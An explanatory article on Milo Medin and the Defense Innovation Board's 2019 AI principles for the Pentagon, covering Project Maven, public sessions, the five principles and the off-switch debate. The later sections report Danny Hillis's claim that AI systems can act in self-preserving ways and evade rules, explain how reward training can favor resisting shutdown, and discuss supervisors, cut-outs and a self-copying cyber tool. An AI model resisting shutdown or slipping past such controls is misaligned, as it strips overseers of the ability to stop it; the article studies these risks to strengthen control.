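# Milo Medin and the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 AI Principles for the Pentagon

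## Milo Medin, the Defense Innovation Board and the Pentagon's request of 2018

The Defense Innovation Board's AI Principles are five ethical recommendations for the US military's use of artificial intelligence, covering both combat and non-combat systems. The board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, approved them on 31 October 2019, and the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) adopted a reworded version in February 2020. Milo Medin, a network engineer who was then a vice president at Google, was among the members who voted for them. Sixteen months before the vote, after a protest by its staff, Google had announced that it was leaving the Pentagon's best-known AI project. The Pentagon asked the board for principles within weeks of that announcement.

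### Medin's career

Medin studied computer science at Berkeley and worked part-time on defense programs at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory while a student. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Medin then ran the network that connected the agency's scientists, along with the main West Coast junction between the networks that made up the early internet. After NASA, Medin was a founder and chief technology officer of Excite@Home, an early seller of broadband over cable television lines, and led the development of its national network. Silicon Flatirons' *Milo Medin*, a biography from a technology policy center in Colorado, describes this career. The Pentagon gave the same outline in DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016).

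A University of Mississippi biography also lists M2Z Networks, a company that wanted to build a national wireless broadband network, and gives 2010 as the year Medin joined Google. Medin first led Google Fiber, the company's home internet service, and later worked mostly on wireless projects, including a system that lets commercial networks share radio spectrum with the federal government. Medin's title throughout was vice president of access services, where "access" means the last stretch of network between the internet and its users.

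Medin left Google after almost eleven years and founded Logos Space Services, which plans to sell satellite network connections to businesses and the military. Via Satellite (2026) reported in February that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved a constellation of 4,178 satellites. The commission put off a decision on the rest of the application, according to the FCC's *Satellite Licensing Division and Satellite Programs and Policy Division Information* (2026).

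### How the board works

Ash Carter, Secretary of Defense under President Obama, set up the Defense Innovation Board in March 2016 to bring private-sector practice into the Pentagon. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Carter announced nine more members, including Medin, on 26 July 2016, but each appointment took effect only after the member completed the department's entry process. Medin had joined by 4 April 2017, when the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) list Medin among ten voting members present.

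The board is a federal advisory committee, so a 1972 statute governs how it meets and what it may do. It meets quarterly and debates and votes in public. Anyone may submit a written comment or ask to speak. The rules that the Department of Defense (2018) published for the July 2018 meeting limited speakers to two minutes. Some sessions are closed, usually because the material is classified.

A 2017 proposal on how the Pentagon should collect and share data illustrates the board's usual process. Members introduced it in January, debated it in April, rewrote it, and approved it unanimously in July. The approval was not binding. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, reminded the audience at the July meeting that the board recommends and does not implement, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017). Carter had accepted three of the board's first eleven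 recommendations before leaving office. The AI principles were also only advisory. In its *AI Principles*, the board wrote that it "does not speak for DoD" and left the department to decide what to do with the advice.

In these early meetings, Medin spoke as a network and software engineer. In April 2017 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, another member, worried that pooling the Pentagon's data would let an enemy get at all of it at once. Medin thought pooled data would be easier to defend, because its owner could control and log access in one coherent way, and because encrypting the data and splitting it across several sites would make it hard to steal. In July Medin turned to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples, and argued that the Pentagon permanently lost training material whenever it failed to collect the recorded data from a returning fighter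 or destroyer. Medin also complained that the Pentagon bought software through a system designed for hardware, and took four or five years to do it. At the first meeting of 2018, Medin led the discussion of a fast track for technology projects and told colleagues that the idea was not yet specific enough to vote on, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2018).

Medin and the board also worked on networks in 2019, while the AI project was under way. *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie, 2019) examined what fifth-generation mobile networks would mean for the Pentagon, including the two ranges of radio spectrum they can use and the positions of China, South Korea, Japan and the United States. That July the Defense Innovation Board (2019) scheduled a vote on "zero trust", a way of securing networks in which no user or device is trusted merely for being inside the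 perimeter.

Medin's Silicon Flatirons biography credits him as a coauthor of the board's reports on 5G, zero trust and AI ethics. The 5G report's title page confirms that he coauthored it. The AI report's title page lists only the board, so the evidence for his coauthorship is the biography.

### Project Maven and Google

At its April 2017 meeting, the board heard an early description of the project that Google later left. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force told members that the service's surveillance aircraft and sensors collected 22 terabytes of data a day, far more than its analysts could work through. He proposed to start with one manageable piece, the video from tactical drones, and to have something working within six months to a year. The minutes do not name Project Maven, but the description fits it. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work launched Maven by memo that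 month, and Shanahan went on to direct it.

Maven used machine learning to find and label objects such as cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Conger and Cameron reported on 6 March 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the project first aimed to detect objects in as many as 38 categories. Their article also first made Google's involvement public. Google had been working on the project since late 2017 through a staffing firm that held the contract. Google responded that it supplied open-source software for recognizing objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

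The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) described the same work less mildly, as help for analysts in aiming bombing strikes against the Islamic State. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, later found that the algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. These accounts are compatible, because software that finds a truck sooner also helps whoever decides whether to hit it. Many of Google's staff objected to that connection.

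About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in the spring of 2018 asking the company to stop its work on a Pentagon contract. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published its own AI principles and promised not to build AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It then wound the work down in cooperation with the Pentagon, according to a company email that The Intercept (2019) quoted.

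Marcuse told the July 2017 meeting that board members played "an advisory role" in Maven and that people from their teams sat on its steering group. Marcuse named no one, and Medin, who attended, appears never to have commented on Maven in public. The Pentagon thus later sought ethical guidance from a board that had advised on the disputed project. A former head of Google's parent company chaired the board, and its members included a serving Google vice president.

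Google has since returned to this kind of work. In 2026 it went ahead with a Pentagon AI contract despite strong opposition from employees, Fortune (2026) reported, although that February it dropped out of a $100 million contest to build voice control for drone swarms. Google attributed the withdrawal to a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed pointed to an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Maven also continued after the dispute, and its successor system now runs in every US military command, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's interview with The Wire China.

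### The request of July 2018

Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, announced the request on 11 July 2018 at a public meeting of the board in Mountain View, Google's home town. He was there to present the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon had created the month before to speed up and coordinate its use of AI. According to C4ISRNET (2018), McCord said the center's work would include "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety", so the department wanted the board's help in drawing up principles by the end of the year.

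The date slipped when the board formally took up the task on 10 October 2018 and gave itself nine months. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018) named Defense Secretary James Mattis as the source of the request and described plans for open meetings around the country and roundtables with academics, companies and international groups. Marcuse promised to include "AI skeptics, department critics" and engineers who had never worked with the Pentagon. The board finished the study fifteen months after the original request.

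Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, had no doubt that the Google protest was behind the Pentagon's request. According to Klare, the department knew that it depended on Silicon Valley's talent, feared more resistance like the protest at Google, and commissioned the study to show that it took ethics seriously. Klare also saw the growing campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons as a source of pressure.

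The official account does not mention Google. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) traces the work to the department's AI strategy, which called for leadership in military ethics, and notes without further detail that DoD leaders tasked the board in July 2018. The board's report also cites Chinese and Russian investment in AI and the wish to discuss norms "long before there has been an incident".

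Internal documents support Klare's account. The Center for Public Integrity obtained a memo sent to roughly 50 defense officials on 28 June 2018, thirteen days before McCord spoke. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," it read, and it warned that the department would lose ground to its adversaries unless it won over the people whose help it needed. The Center described the ethics review and the Joint AI Center as the two steps the Pentagon took to calm opposition among AI engineers. Marcuse, who managed the review, came close to confirming this. He told the Center that China can conscript its experts but American engineers "have to choose to work with us", so the department had to offer them a commitment they could check.

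The department probably also had a less lofty motive. Officials had been discussing whether to tell the military's weapons engineers more plainly that existing policy allowed autonomy in weapons. The Center reported that the Maven dispute halted that discussion and that the department's leaders decided to seek the board's support first.

The protest Klare points to explains the timing of the Pentagon's request much better than it explains the board's interest in the subject, which began earlier. In July 2017, eight months before the public learned of Google's contract, board member Michael McQuade said that autonomous decision-making kept coming up on the board's visits and that its Science and Technology Subcommittee should look into the moral and chain-of-command questions.

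### The rules already in force

US forces were already bound by the law of war when the board wrote its principles. That law consists of treaties the United States has accepted, such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states. The Pentagon's law of war manual rests on five principles: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction (between combatants and civilians) and honor. These apply whatever technology is in use. If the military puts AI into a weapon, its lawyers must still check that the weapon is not inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. A commander who relies on AI for advice must still act in good faith on the information at hand and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. But as the board pointed out, the law of war does not cover every situation in which the department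 might use AI.

The second set of rules, Directive 3000.09, was narrower and covered autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it slightly in May 2017. As the Defense Innovation Board noted in its report, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human input. A weapon that can do this meets the definition even if a human supervises it and can override it.

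In 2019, the directive did not ban such weapons. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not define the phrase. Several officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the phrase confused people inside the Pentagon. The directive also required that, before the department bought any weapon that a computer could direct to start a lethal attack, three senior officials review it. At the time of the Center's reporting, no weapon had gone through that review.

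The directive did not cover AI, which is easy to confuse with autonomy, and the board took care to separate the two. Autonomy concerns what a system does without a person stepping in. The board defined AI as a family of information-processing techniques for performing a goal-oriented task, together with the means to reason in pursuit of that task. A ship's gun that fires by a fixed rule at anything approaching above a certain speed is autonomous, though it has learned nothing from data. Maven used machine learning, but it labeled images for a human analyst and attacked nothing, so it did not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Software that schedules repairs or sorts personnel files does not meet it either.

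The most disputed military AI project of the day therefore fell outside the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous machines. The board aimed its principles at gaps like this and meant them to supplement existing law and policy. Marcuse did not expect the board to try to change the directive.

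## The listening sessions and the drafting, January to October 2019

The board planned to visit three universities in early 2019. At each it would hold a closed discussion with invited experts and a public listening session, where anyone could address board members for a few minutes. It held all three closed discussions but only two of the public sessions.

### Harvard and Carnegie Mellon

Inside Defense reported that the first public session was scheduled for 23 January at Harvard. Advisory committees must announce public meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but a partial government shutdown had closed the office that publishes it. The board cancelled the public session and met only with the experts, on 22 January.

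Press counts of the sessions differ because of this. VentureBeat counted three public sessions, with Harvard as the first. The Defense Innovation Board correctly counted two, and Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019) described the 14 March meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as the first.

Michael McQuade, who presented the AI project at board meetings, was Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research. Ten days before the session there, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, sent the Science and Technology Subcommittee its *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019), which called the principles a "critical next step" toward responsible military use of AI.

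The board sought people from different disciplines and with different attitudes to the Pentagon for the closed sessions. Participants included Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist; Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director; Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Michael Klare, who later traced the project to the Google protest. Frank Long, a Google product manager, also took part, and two of the company's policy staff gave interviews. Several participants asked the board to withhold their names. The board noted that the participants it named did not necessarily endorse the result.

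### The arguments at Stanford

The Stanford session on 25 April drew about two dozen speakers, who had up to five minutes each. Charles Allen, a deputy general counsel at the Pentagon, spoke before them and made the department's legal case, C4ISRNET (2019) reported. He said that the law of war applies to AI as it does to any other technology, and argued that AI could help the military protect civilians because automatic target recognition could make weapons more accurate. He gave Project Maven as an example, saying that its software could help commanders identify civilians and so reduce harm to them, according to VentureBeat.

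Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, asked the board to distinguish hitting a target accurately from identifying it correctly, since a weapon can hit exactly the person its operator aimed at even if that person is a civilian. She added that judging who is a combatant is harder than ever in irregular warfare. Allen's example only partly answers her point, because software that labels a shape in a video as a person gives an analyst more information but does not establish whether that person is a lawful target. Peter Dixon, a former marine whose company received Pentagon funding, sided with Allen and asked whether more civilians would die from a lack of information or from having it.

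Other speakers were more worried about how the systems would fail. Herb Lin of Stanford thought people trust computers too much, and wanted military AI to report how confident it is in its conclusions. Sometimes, Lin said, the right output is "I have no idea what I'm doing here, don't trust me". Amanda Askell, a research scientist at OpenAI, described a navigation system that moves vehicles into foreign territory in conditions unlike any it has processed before. With no checks, or imperfect ones, such a mistake could start an unintended conflict. Askell proposed that policymakers work closely with the people who build the systems, though she saw a wide gap in understanding between AI researchers and defense experts.

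The Future of Life Institute had eleven written recommendations, and its cofounder Anthony Aguirre presented the case for testing. He argued that the military should try to trick its own systems into unethical decisions before an enemy does, for instance by firing rockets from a school. The institute also wanted a central register of the military's autonomous systems, with the Inspector General and congressional committees overseeing it.

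Two speakers drew different conclusions from foreign competition. Mira Lane, who headed ethics and society at Microsoft, expected that the United States would have to respond with its own technology if adversaries built autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had campaigned for a ban on such weapons, pointed out that AI is easy to copy, unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials. He argued that no country would keep its lead for long, so Americans should expect to face these weapons themselves.

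Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots raised the objection most relevant to the board's task. Kosmyna said that international law requires individual humans to be responsible, but that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap" in which it is unclear whether the programmer, the commander or the machine would answer for an unlawful killing. Kosmyna also asked whether a commander would be willing and able to understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions, and thought semi-autonomous systems could fulfill the promise of greater accuracy and fewer deaths.

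Press coverage of the session includes one remark by Medin. VentureBeat paraphrased him as saying that the board's report would deal with autonomous weapons but also with "more mundane things", such as AI that helps with or automates administrative tasks. The article places the remark beside comments that another member, Richard Murray, made to reporters after the session, so Medin may have been talking to reporters too. C4ISRNET's account does not mention Medin. Neither article is a full record of the afternoon, since the Pentagon's video, DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board public listening session on AI ethics, Stanford, CA* (2019), runs for 97 minutes.

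The remark fairly described what the board later wrote, though most of the speakers had come to talk about weapons. When the board published the principles in October, McQuade told reporters that it had concentrated "as much on non-combat as on combat systems", according to Breaking Defense.

### How the board wrote the principles

Schmidt, as chair, had given the project to the Science and Technology Subcommittee. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons, joined as an outside expert, either a special government employee or an adviser, and wrote the text with the subcommittee's members. Roff, the board and its staff first surveyed the AI principles that other organizations had already published. The host of a 2022 Brookings Institution event, *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*, introduced Roff as having served on the board. This was imprecise, because Roff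 worked for the board on this project but was not a voting member.

Medin's share in the writing is harder to determine. At the board's meeting on 10 July 2019, Schmidt asked him to report on the subcommittee's current projects. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Medin covered zero trust, a battlefield network and the digitizing of a military collection of tissue samples. He spoke for the subcommittee that helped write the AI principles, which fits the biography's claim of coauthorship, but McQuade reported on the principles separately.

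The Pentagon was heavily involved in the process. A working group that it formed in August 2018 met monthly and included roughly 25 organizations, among them the armed services, their lawyers, the Joint AI Center (JAIC) and several research contractors. Officials from partner countries also attended. Later, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft and pointed out where it might cause problems in operations. The board revised it to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness". The board also sent the document to outside specialists for review.

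The Defense Innovation Board tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a plan as an opponent would, and in a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through a scenario step by step. It wrote that it used both to try the principles on realistic policy problems and on current intelligence about how AI might be used in war.

The board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) lists submissions from Lin, Walsh, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Arms Control Association and the weapons maker Raytheon. The board began with 25 draft principles and reduced them to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

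### "Responsible" and the accountability gap

The board's first principle is that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over the Pentagon's AI systems and remain responsible for their development, deployment, use and outcomes. Breaking Defense gave the example of a medical robot that injects the wrong drug and kills a patient. The people who built and deployed the robot must answer for the death. McQuade told reporters that nobody could say "the machine screwed up, oh well".

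That disposes of one of Kosmyna's three candidates. In the board's view an AI system is a tool with no legal or moral agency, so it cannot take the blame. The board then set out who can, at each stage:

- Before a system enters service, the people with authority over its design, purchase, testing and training are responsible.
- During fighting, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use it.
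- Afterwards, the military can punish individuals who broke the law, and the United States as a state answers for any breach of international law.

The board took this idea of nested responsibility from Roff's earlier papers on human control of weapons, one of them written with Richard Moyes.

Kosmyna had also asked whether a commander can understand the system, and the board made this a condition in its scheme. It compared a commander's decision to informed consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed, so commanders need training and adequate information about how the system behaves. But the board conceded that when parts of a system come from machine learning, people may find it harder to tell that it is failing or has strayed outside its intended use. If a commander had the required training, acted in good faith and could not have foreseen the failure, and the engineers and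 testers had followed every procedure, the United States might still be answerable, but perhaps no individual would be. The board also noted that the government protects some contractors from third-party claims, which may encourage them to take more risks.

Defenders of military AI reply that none of this is new. Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, argued that many existing weapons already choose their own aimpoints, including air-to-air missiles that find a target only after launch. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, also supported the board's project. Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that no weapon is infallible and that accountability for AI should work as it does for any other means of warfare. This is persuasive for a missile whose faults engineers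 know well, but less so for a system whose users may not recognize its failures, which was the case Kosmyna had raised.

The principle also does not specify how much a machine may decide. The board took the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09 and defended it by quoting a 2016 statement in which US diplomats argued that no single standard could suit every weapon and situation. Breaking Defense observed that the wording could conceivably permit a weapon that chooses to kill on its own, as long as humans were responsible for the results. The board did not adopt the limit on such weapons that Kosmyna's campaign wanted.

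The board gave a more practical answer to Askell's point about accidental conflict. It wrote that people need time and means to back out of an escalating situation, and that AI systems reacting to each other at high speed could deprive them of both. Its model was the stock market's "circuit breakers", which halt trading once prices cross a set threshold. Military equivalents might include a cap on the force a system may use, or extra authorizations for certain operations.

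### Equitable, traceable and reliable

"Equitable" means that the department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. If the military trained software to pick candidates for promotion based on its past decisions, for example, the software could repeat any prejudice in those decisions. The board cited a real case in Idaho, where a judge ruled in 2016 that the state had arbitrarily deprived disabled adults of benefits by relying on an automated tool with faulty data and statistical errors. The board admitted that the tool may have been a formula rather than AI, but expected that AI could do the same kind of damage.

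The board avoided the usual word "fair" because the Pentagon does not want fair fights. It accepted some bias, since a targeting system should be biased toward enemy combatants and away from civilians. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, because in combat the department already intends to harm its adversaries. The board did not address Suchman's concern here. A system that systematically mistakes one group of civilians for fighters is biased in the way the principle forbids, and it does far more harm than a system that unfairly denies someone a promotion.

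"Traceable" means that the department's technical experts should understand how a system was made and works, and that others should be able to audit its data sources, methods and design documents. The board liked the "datasheet", a record that accompanies a data set and states who collected the data, when, from what population and for what purpose. An engineer who wanted to reuse images from one region to train software for another could then check whether they were suitable. For deployed systems, the board suggested logs of who used them and why, and regular tests with made-up cases to reveal bias or unexpected changes in behavior.

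This principle requires experts to understand the technology and the process behind it, but it does not require an explanation for each output. The board treated such explanations as one aid to reliability and thought the need for them depended on the stakes. Breaking Defense overstated the requirement when it summarized the principle as a demand that AI make decisions in a way humans can understand.

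"Reliable" means that every system should have an explicit, well-defined domain of use, and that the department should test its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it is in service. Askell's navigation system would not meet this standard if it had been tested only on familiar roads and its operators then sent it somewhere else. The board acknowledged that traditional tests do not suffice for software that keeps learning after deployment, because the software changes after it has passed them. It thought that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible" where several AI systems interact, since there are too many possible situations to try or simulate. It called for new research and testing methods, and accepted lighter testing where little was at risk.

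The fifth principle, "governable", concerns stopping a system that misbehaves, and the board was still changing its wording on the day of the vote.

### The twelve recommendations

Alongside the principles, the board proposed twelve actions to put them into practice. They fall into five types.

| Type | What the board recommended | Who would act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy and oversight | Make the principles formal policy; create a department-wide AI steering committee; classify AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk; check that the department follows the principles | The Deputy Secretary of Defense for the committee; the JAIC for the rest |
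| Skills | Develop AI engineering as a discipline; train staff from junior personnel to senior leaders | The research and engineering office with the services' laboratories; all parts of the department |
| Research | Study how AI affects deterrence and escalation; make AI results easier to reproduce; fund university research on safety, security and robustness | The policy office and the Office of Net Assessment for the first; the research and engineering office for the others |
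| Testing | Set benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with human performance; improve test methods | The research and engineering office; the developmental testing office |
| Outside discussion | Hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness | The JAIC |

The risk classification was meant to speed up the use of mature technology where risk was low and bring more scrutiny to systems that were untried or could do serious harm. None of the twelve recommendations prohibits a use of AI or sets a deadline.

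The board asked the JAIC to take on four of the twelve tasks, including checking whether the department was following the principles. The JAIC would therefore be checking work it existed to promote. The Future of Life Institute had proposed oversight by the Inspector General and Congress, but the board did not adopt that proposal.

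## The vote of 31 October 2019 and what Medin said about the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board approved its AI principles on the morning of Thursday 31 October 2019, in an auditorium at Georgetown University in Washington. Its minutes list 12 voting members, seven in the room and five on the phone. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* put the full board at 16. There were 335 people signed up to attend, and another 142 followed a livestream.

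The members voted on six proposals that morning. The last was the AI principles, which Michael McQuade presented. Medin and another member, Mark Sirangelo, led the discussion of "fully networked command, control and communications", a proposal on military networks, and spoke about organizational silos and what was technically possible. Medin also joined the discussion of zero trust, which Richard Murray presented.

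The debate that followed was mostly about the off switch. The minutes cover it in two sentences. They list seven members as the main participants: Danny Hillis, Murray, McQuade, "Milo Medina", Daniela Rus, Jen Pahlka and Schmidt. They also record that technical difficulties made the discussion hard. Hillis, who wanted the wording changed, was one of the five on the phone.

The minutes refer to an attached transcript, but the attachment is blank. The fullest record is therefore the official video, DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Holds Quarterly Public Meeting* (2019), which runs for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Reporters quoted Hillis and Schmidt from the debate but quoted Medin from a press conference afterwards, so his remarks there are the best written source for his position.

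Schmidt then called the vote, and the principles passed with all in favor. Defense Daily (2019) reported that it was a voice vote, so there is no list of how each member voted. The evidence that Medin voted yes is that he was present and that both the minutes and the Department of Defense recorded the approval as unanimous.

Members of the public spoke only after the vote, so nobody outside the board could comment on the new wording before it passed. One commenter asked how the military could avoid racial bias in facial recognition, but the rules barred board members from answering public comments.

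### Hillis's objection and the two wordings

Under the "governable" principle, an AI system should do its intended job, detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and be possible to stop if it escalates a conflict or otherwise behaves in ways nobody intended. The Defense Innovation Board noted that harm could include damage to the Pentagon's own infrastructure and communications, or to its ability to make decisions. The board's members changed only the part about stopping a system.

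Hillis is a computer theorist who cofounded the technology company Applied Invention. He told the board that AI systems can develop behavior their designers find very hard to predict, and that some of it is "kind of self preserving". According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown, he said that systems he had tried to govern had found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". He considered this one of the most dangerous things about them.

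A system can act to preserve itself without having anything like an instinct for survival. If engineers train it by rewarding finished tasks, a shutdown reduces its reward, so the training can favor behavior that keeps it running.

Hillis therefore wanted the board to state explicitly that every Pentagon AI system must have a reliable way for a human to deactivate it. According to Defense Daily, Schmidt proposed a compromise that would let either a human or an automatic system deactivate it, and the board accepted.

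| Version | What it required | Is an automatic cut-off enough by itself? | Is a human switch enough by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | An ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that misbehave | Yes | Unclear, though Medin thought the draft allowed it |
| Hillis's proposal | A reliable way for a human to deactivate any system | No | Yes |
| Approved text | A design that allows "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Yes | Yes |

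The draft was unclear because its grammatical subject was "DoD AI systems", so read literally, it made the systems themselves responsible for shutting down whatever was misbehaving. Breaking Defense read it that way and objected that this would require more awareness of itself and its surroundings than any existing AI had. The same article paraphrased Medin as telling reporters that the original wording also let a human disengage an errant system. He said the word "human" was added because Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there".

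Medin, then, saw the amendment as making explicit what the board already meant. Hillis got the word "human" but less than he had asked for, because the "or" after it means that a system with only an automatic cut-off still satisfies the principle.

The late change also explains why news reports from that day give different wordings. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* and FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* both give the draft wording, though the FedScoop article also describes the amendment. VentureBeat reported an amendment that mentioned only "human disengagement", which is closer to Hillis's proposal than to the "human or automated" wording in the board's final report.

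### Why the board did not require a complete shutdown

Even the approved principle does not require the Pentagon to be able to disable every AI system completely. The board explained in footnote 85 of the supporting document, the longer of its two reports, that the military already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. For example, no one can recall an artillery shell once the gun has fired.

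In the same footnote, the board conceded much of Hillis's case. It wrote that AI systems might behave in undesirable ways that conventional systems do not, for instance when two opposing systems react to each other and produce something like a "flash crash", the sudden market collapse that automated trading can cause. It also wrote that concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable". It thought complete shutdown was worth discussing but left it out of the principle.

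The comparison with existing weapons is persuasive for a missile in its last seconds of flight but much weaker for a system that operates for weeks. A shell cannot be recalled, but it also cannot choose a new target, and the gunner knows roughly where it will land. An AI system that keeps learning may do something its operators could not have predicted when they launched it, so being unable to stop it is a much larger risk.

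The board treated the off switch as part of a system's overall design, not a simple component that engineers could add at the end. It expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and wanted designers to catalog the possible failures in advance. These included enemy manipulation, systems modifying themselves, and breakdowns between people and machines. The board also wanted designs that could isolate a failing part or let an operator interrupt the system safely.

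Safe interruption is difficult when a system learns continually, because each interruption becomes part of the experience it learns from. An operator who keeps stopping a robot at the same doorway may teach it to avoid the doorway or the operator. The board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some systems trained by reward can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. It also cited later work extending this result to several systems acting at once, which is closer to military conditions.

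For high-risk uses, the board wanted systems to detect when they had moved outside their intended domain. Some should then ask a human operator for guidance, and others should halt. The board advised against using a system if operators could see that its full deployment might lead to unintended harm.

### What Medin told reporters

Medin, McQuade and Schmidt discussed human control with the press that day, and two outlets reported Medin's remarks at some length. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) gives the more detailed account, though it misspells his name as "Medlin" throughout.

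Medin's main point was that the off switch could be automatic. The Pentagon should be able to detect problems, he said, and "turn them off through an automated system". As Breaking Defense paraphrased him, the safety feature could be conventional software rather than another AI. The software would follow predictable if-then rules while monitoring the more intelligent but less predictable AI. In some cases, the safety feature could instead be a hardware cut-out that makes certain actions physically impossible.

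The article adds an example in parentheses, apparently the reporter's own,
about the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. The gear is a good example of a hardware cut-out because it prevented one specific accident whatever the pilot did.

Federal News Network quoted Medin describing a third option, in which engineers decide what the software must never do. They then put "hardware or a dedicated processor or something in place" to supervise it, so that the software "never, ever does that". According to the outlet's paraphrase, this would look much like how government and industry already build standard IT systems.

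All three options rely on a supervisor that checks only one or two conditions and is small enough for engineers to inspect line by line. The learning system it supervises may contain millions of numerical settings that no engineer can read as rules. The supervisor only has to detect the forbidden action and block it in time, so engineers do not need to predict what the AI will do.

Medin was also confident in the Pentagon's existing practices. "The department does have ethical principles already," he told reporters. Breaking Defense paraphrased him as pointing to the department's sophisticated engineering process and to after-action reviews, in which units examine an operation to find out what went wrong. He said the military had been good about safety "because of this entire [process]", and that its concern for making systems work as intended "will not change with AI-based systems".

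The board's report supports the first half of this argument. It cites the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had accumulated more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident, as evidence that the department can build a culture of safety around dangerous technology. But a reactor does not learn from experience and change its behavior. The board wrote that AI's "unique characteristics and fragilities require new ways" of dealing with unintended consequences.

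After-action reviews also depend on records of what the system did, and the board warned that small systems at the front, with tight limits on weight and power, may not be able to store enough data. It suggested research into that tradeoff. Medin may have meant only that the military would remain as careful as before, not that its current methods would be enough.

### An illustration: a drone with a fixed boundary

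Suppose a military surveillance drone uses AI to choose its route and must not cross a national border. This example does not describe any system that Medin or the board discussed. Engineers add a separate processor with its own satellite receiver and a stored map of the border. The AI cannot change the processor's program or map.

1. The AI sends a course to the flight controls, and the command passes through the separate processor.
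2. Several times a second, the processor compares the drone's position and heading with the map.
3. If the drone is outside a safety margin, the processor lets the AI's command through.
4. If the drone is inside the margin and heading for the border, the processor blocks the command and hands control to a simple autopilot that turns the drone around.

The margin depends on speed. If the drone flies at 50 meters a second and needs eight seconds to turn, it could travel up to 400 meters toward the border while turning, so the margin must be larger than that. If a human operator needed another 20 seconds to notice the problem and send the command, the drone would cover a further 1,000 meters, which is the practical case for Medin's automatic switch.

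The processor responds only to position and heading, so it would catch many different faults. The AI might have a programming error, it might have learned in training that routes across the border are shorter, or an enemy might have tampered with its software. Engineers would not need to find the cause to prevent the crossing, which is an advantage over trying to make the AI itself obey the rule.

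The same simplicity limits what the processor can catch. The drone could stay well inside the border and label an ambulance as a missile launcher, and an officer could order a strike based on that label. It could also circle close to the border in a pattern that the other side's radar operators mistake for the start of an attack. The board was worried about this kind of "unintended escalatory" behavior, but the processor would not intervene because nobody wrote a rule against it.

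Even the rule the processor does have can fail if an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that make it calculate the wrong position, or if a technician loads an outdated map. Engineers must also choose a safe response. Turning around is reasonable over open country, but a processor that cut the engine could drop the drone on a town.

### Why cyber operations are harder

The drone can be kept within a boundary because its location is easy to measure. But in operations on computer networks, Medin told Federal News Network, "you don't have the ability to limit scope in the same way" as in the physical world. He added that interlinked systems may have consequences that are "not as easily understood", and he expected the department to face its complex questions in this area.

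A hypothetical AI tool could disable the computers behind an enemy's air defenses. Engineers could give it a list of permitted machines and a supervisor that blocks any action against others. But one of the listed machines might also route calls for a hospital, and the tool could cut off those calls because the supervisor checks only whether a machine is on the list, not what else depends on it. If the tool had copied itself to several machines, stopping one copy would leave the others running.

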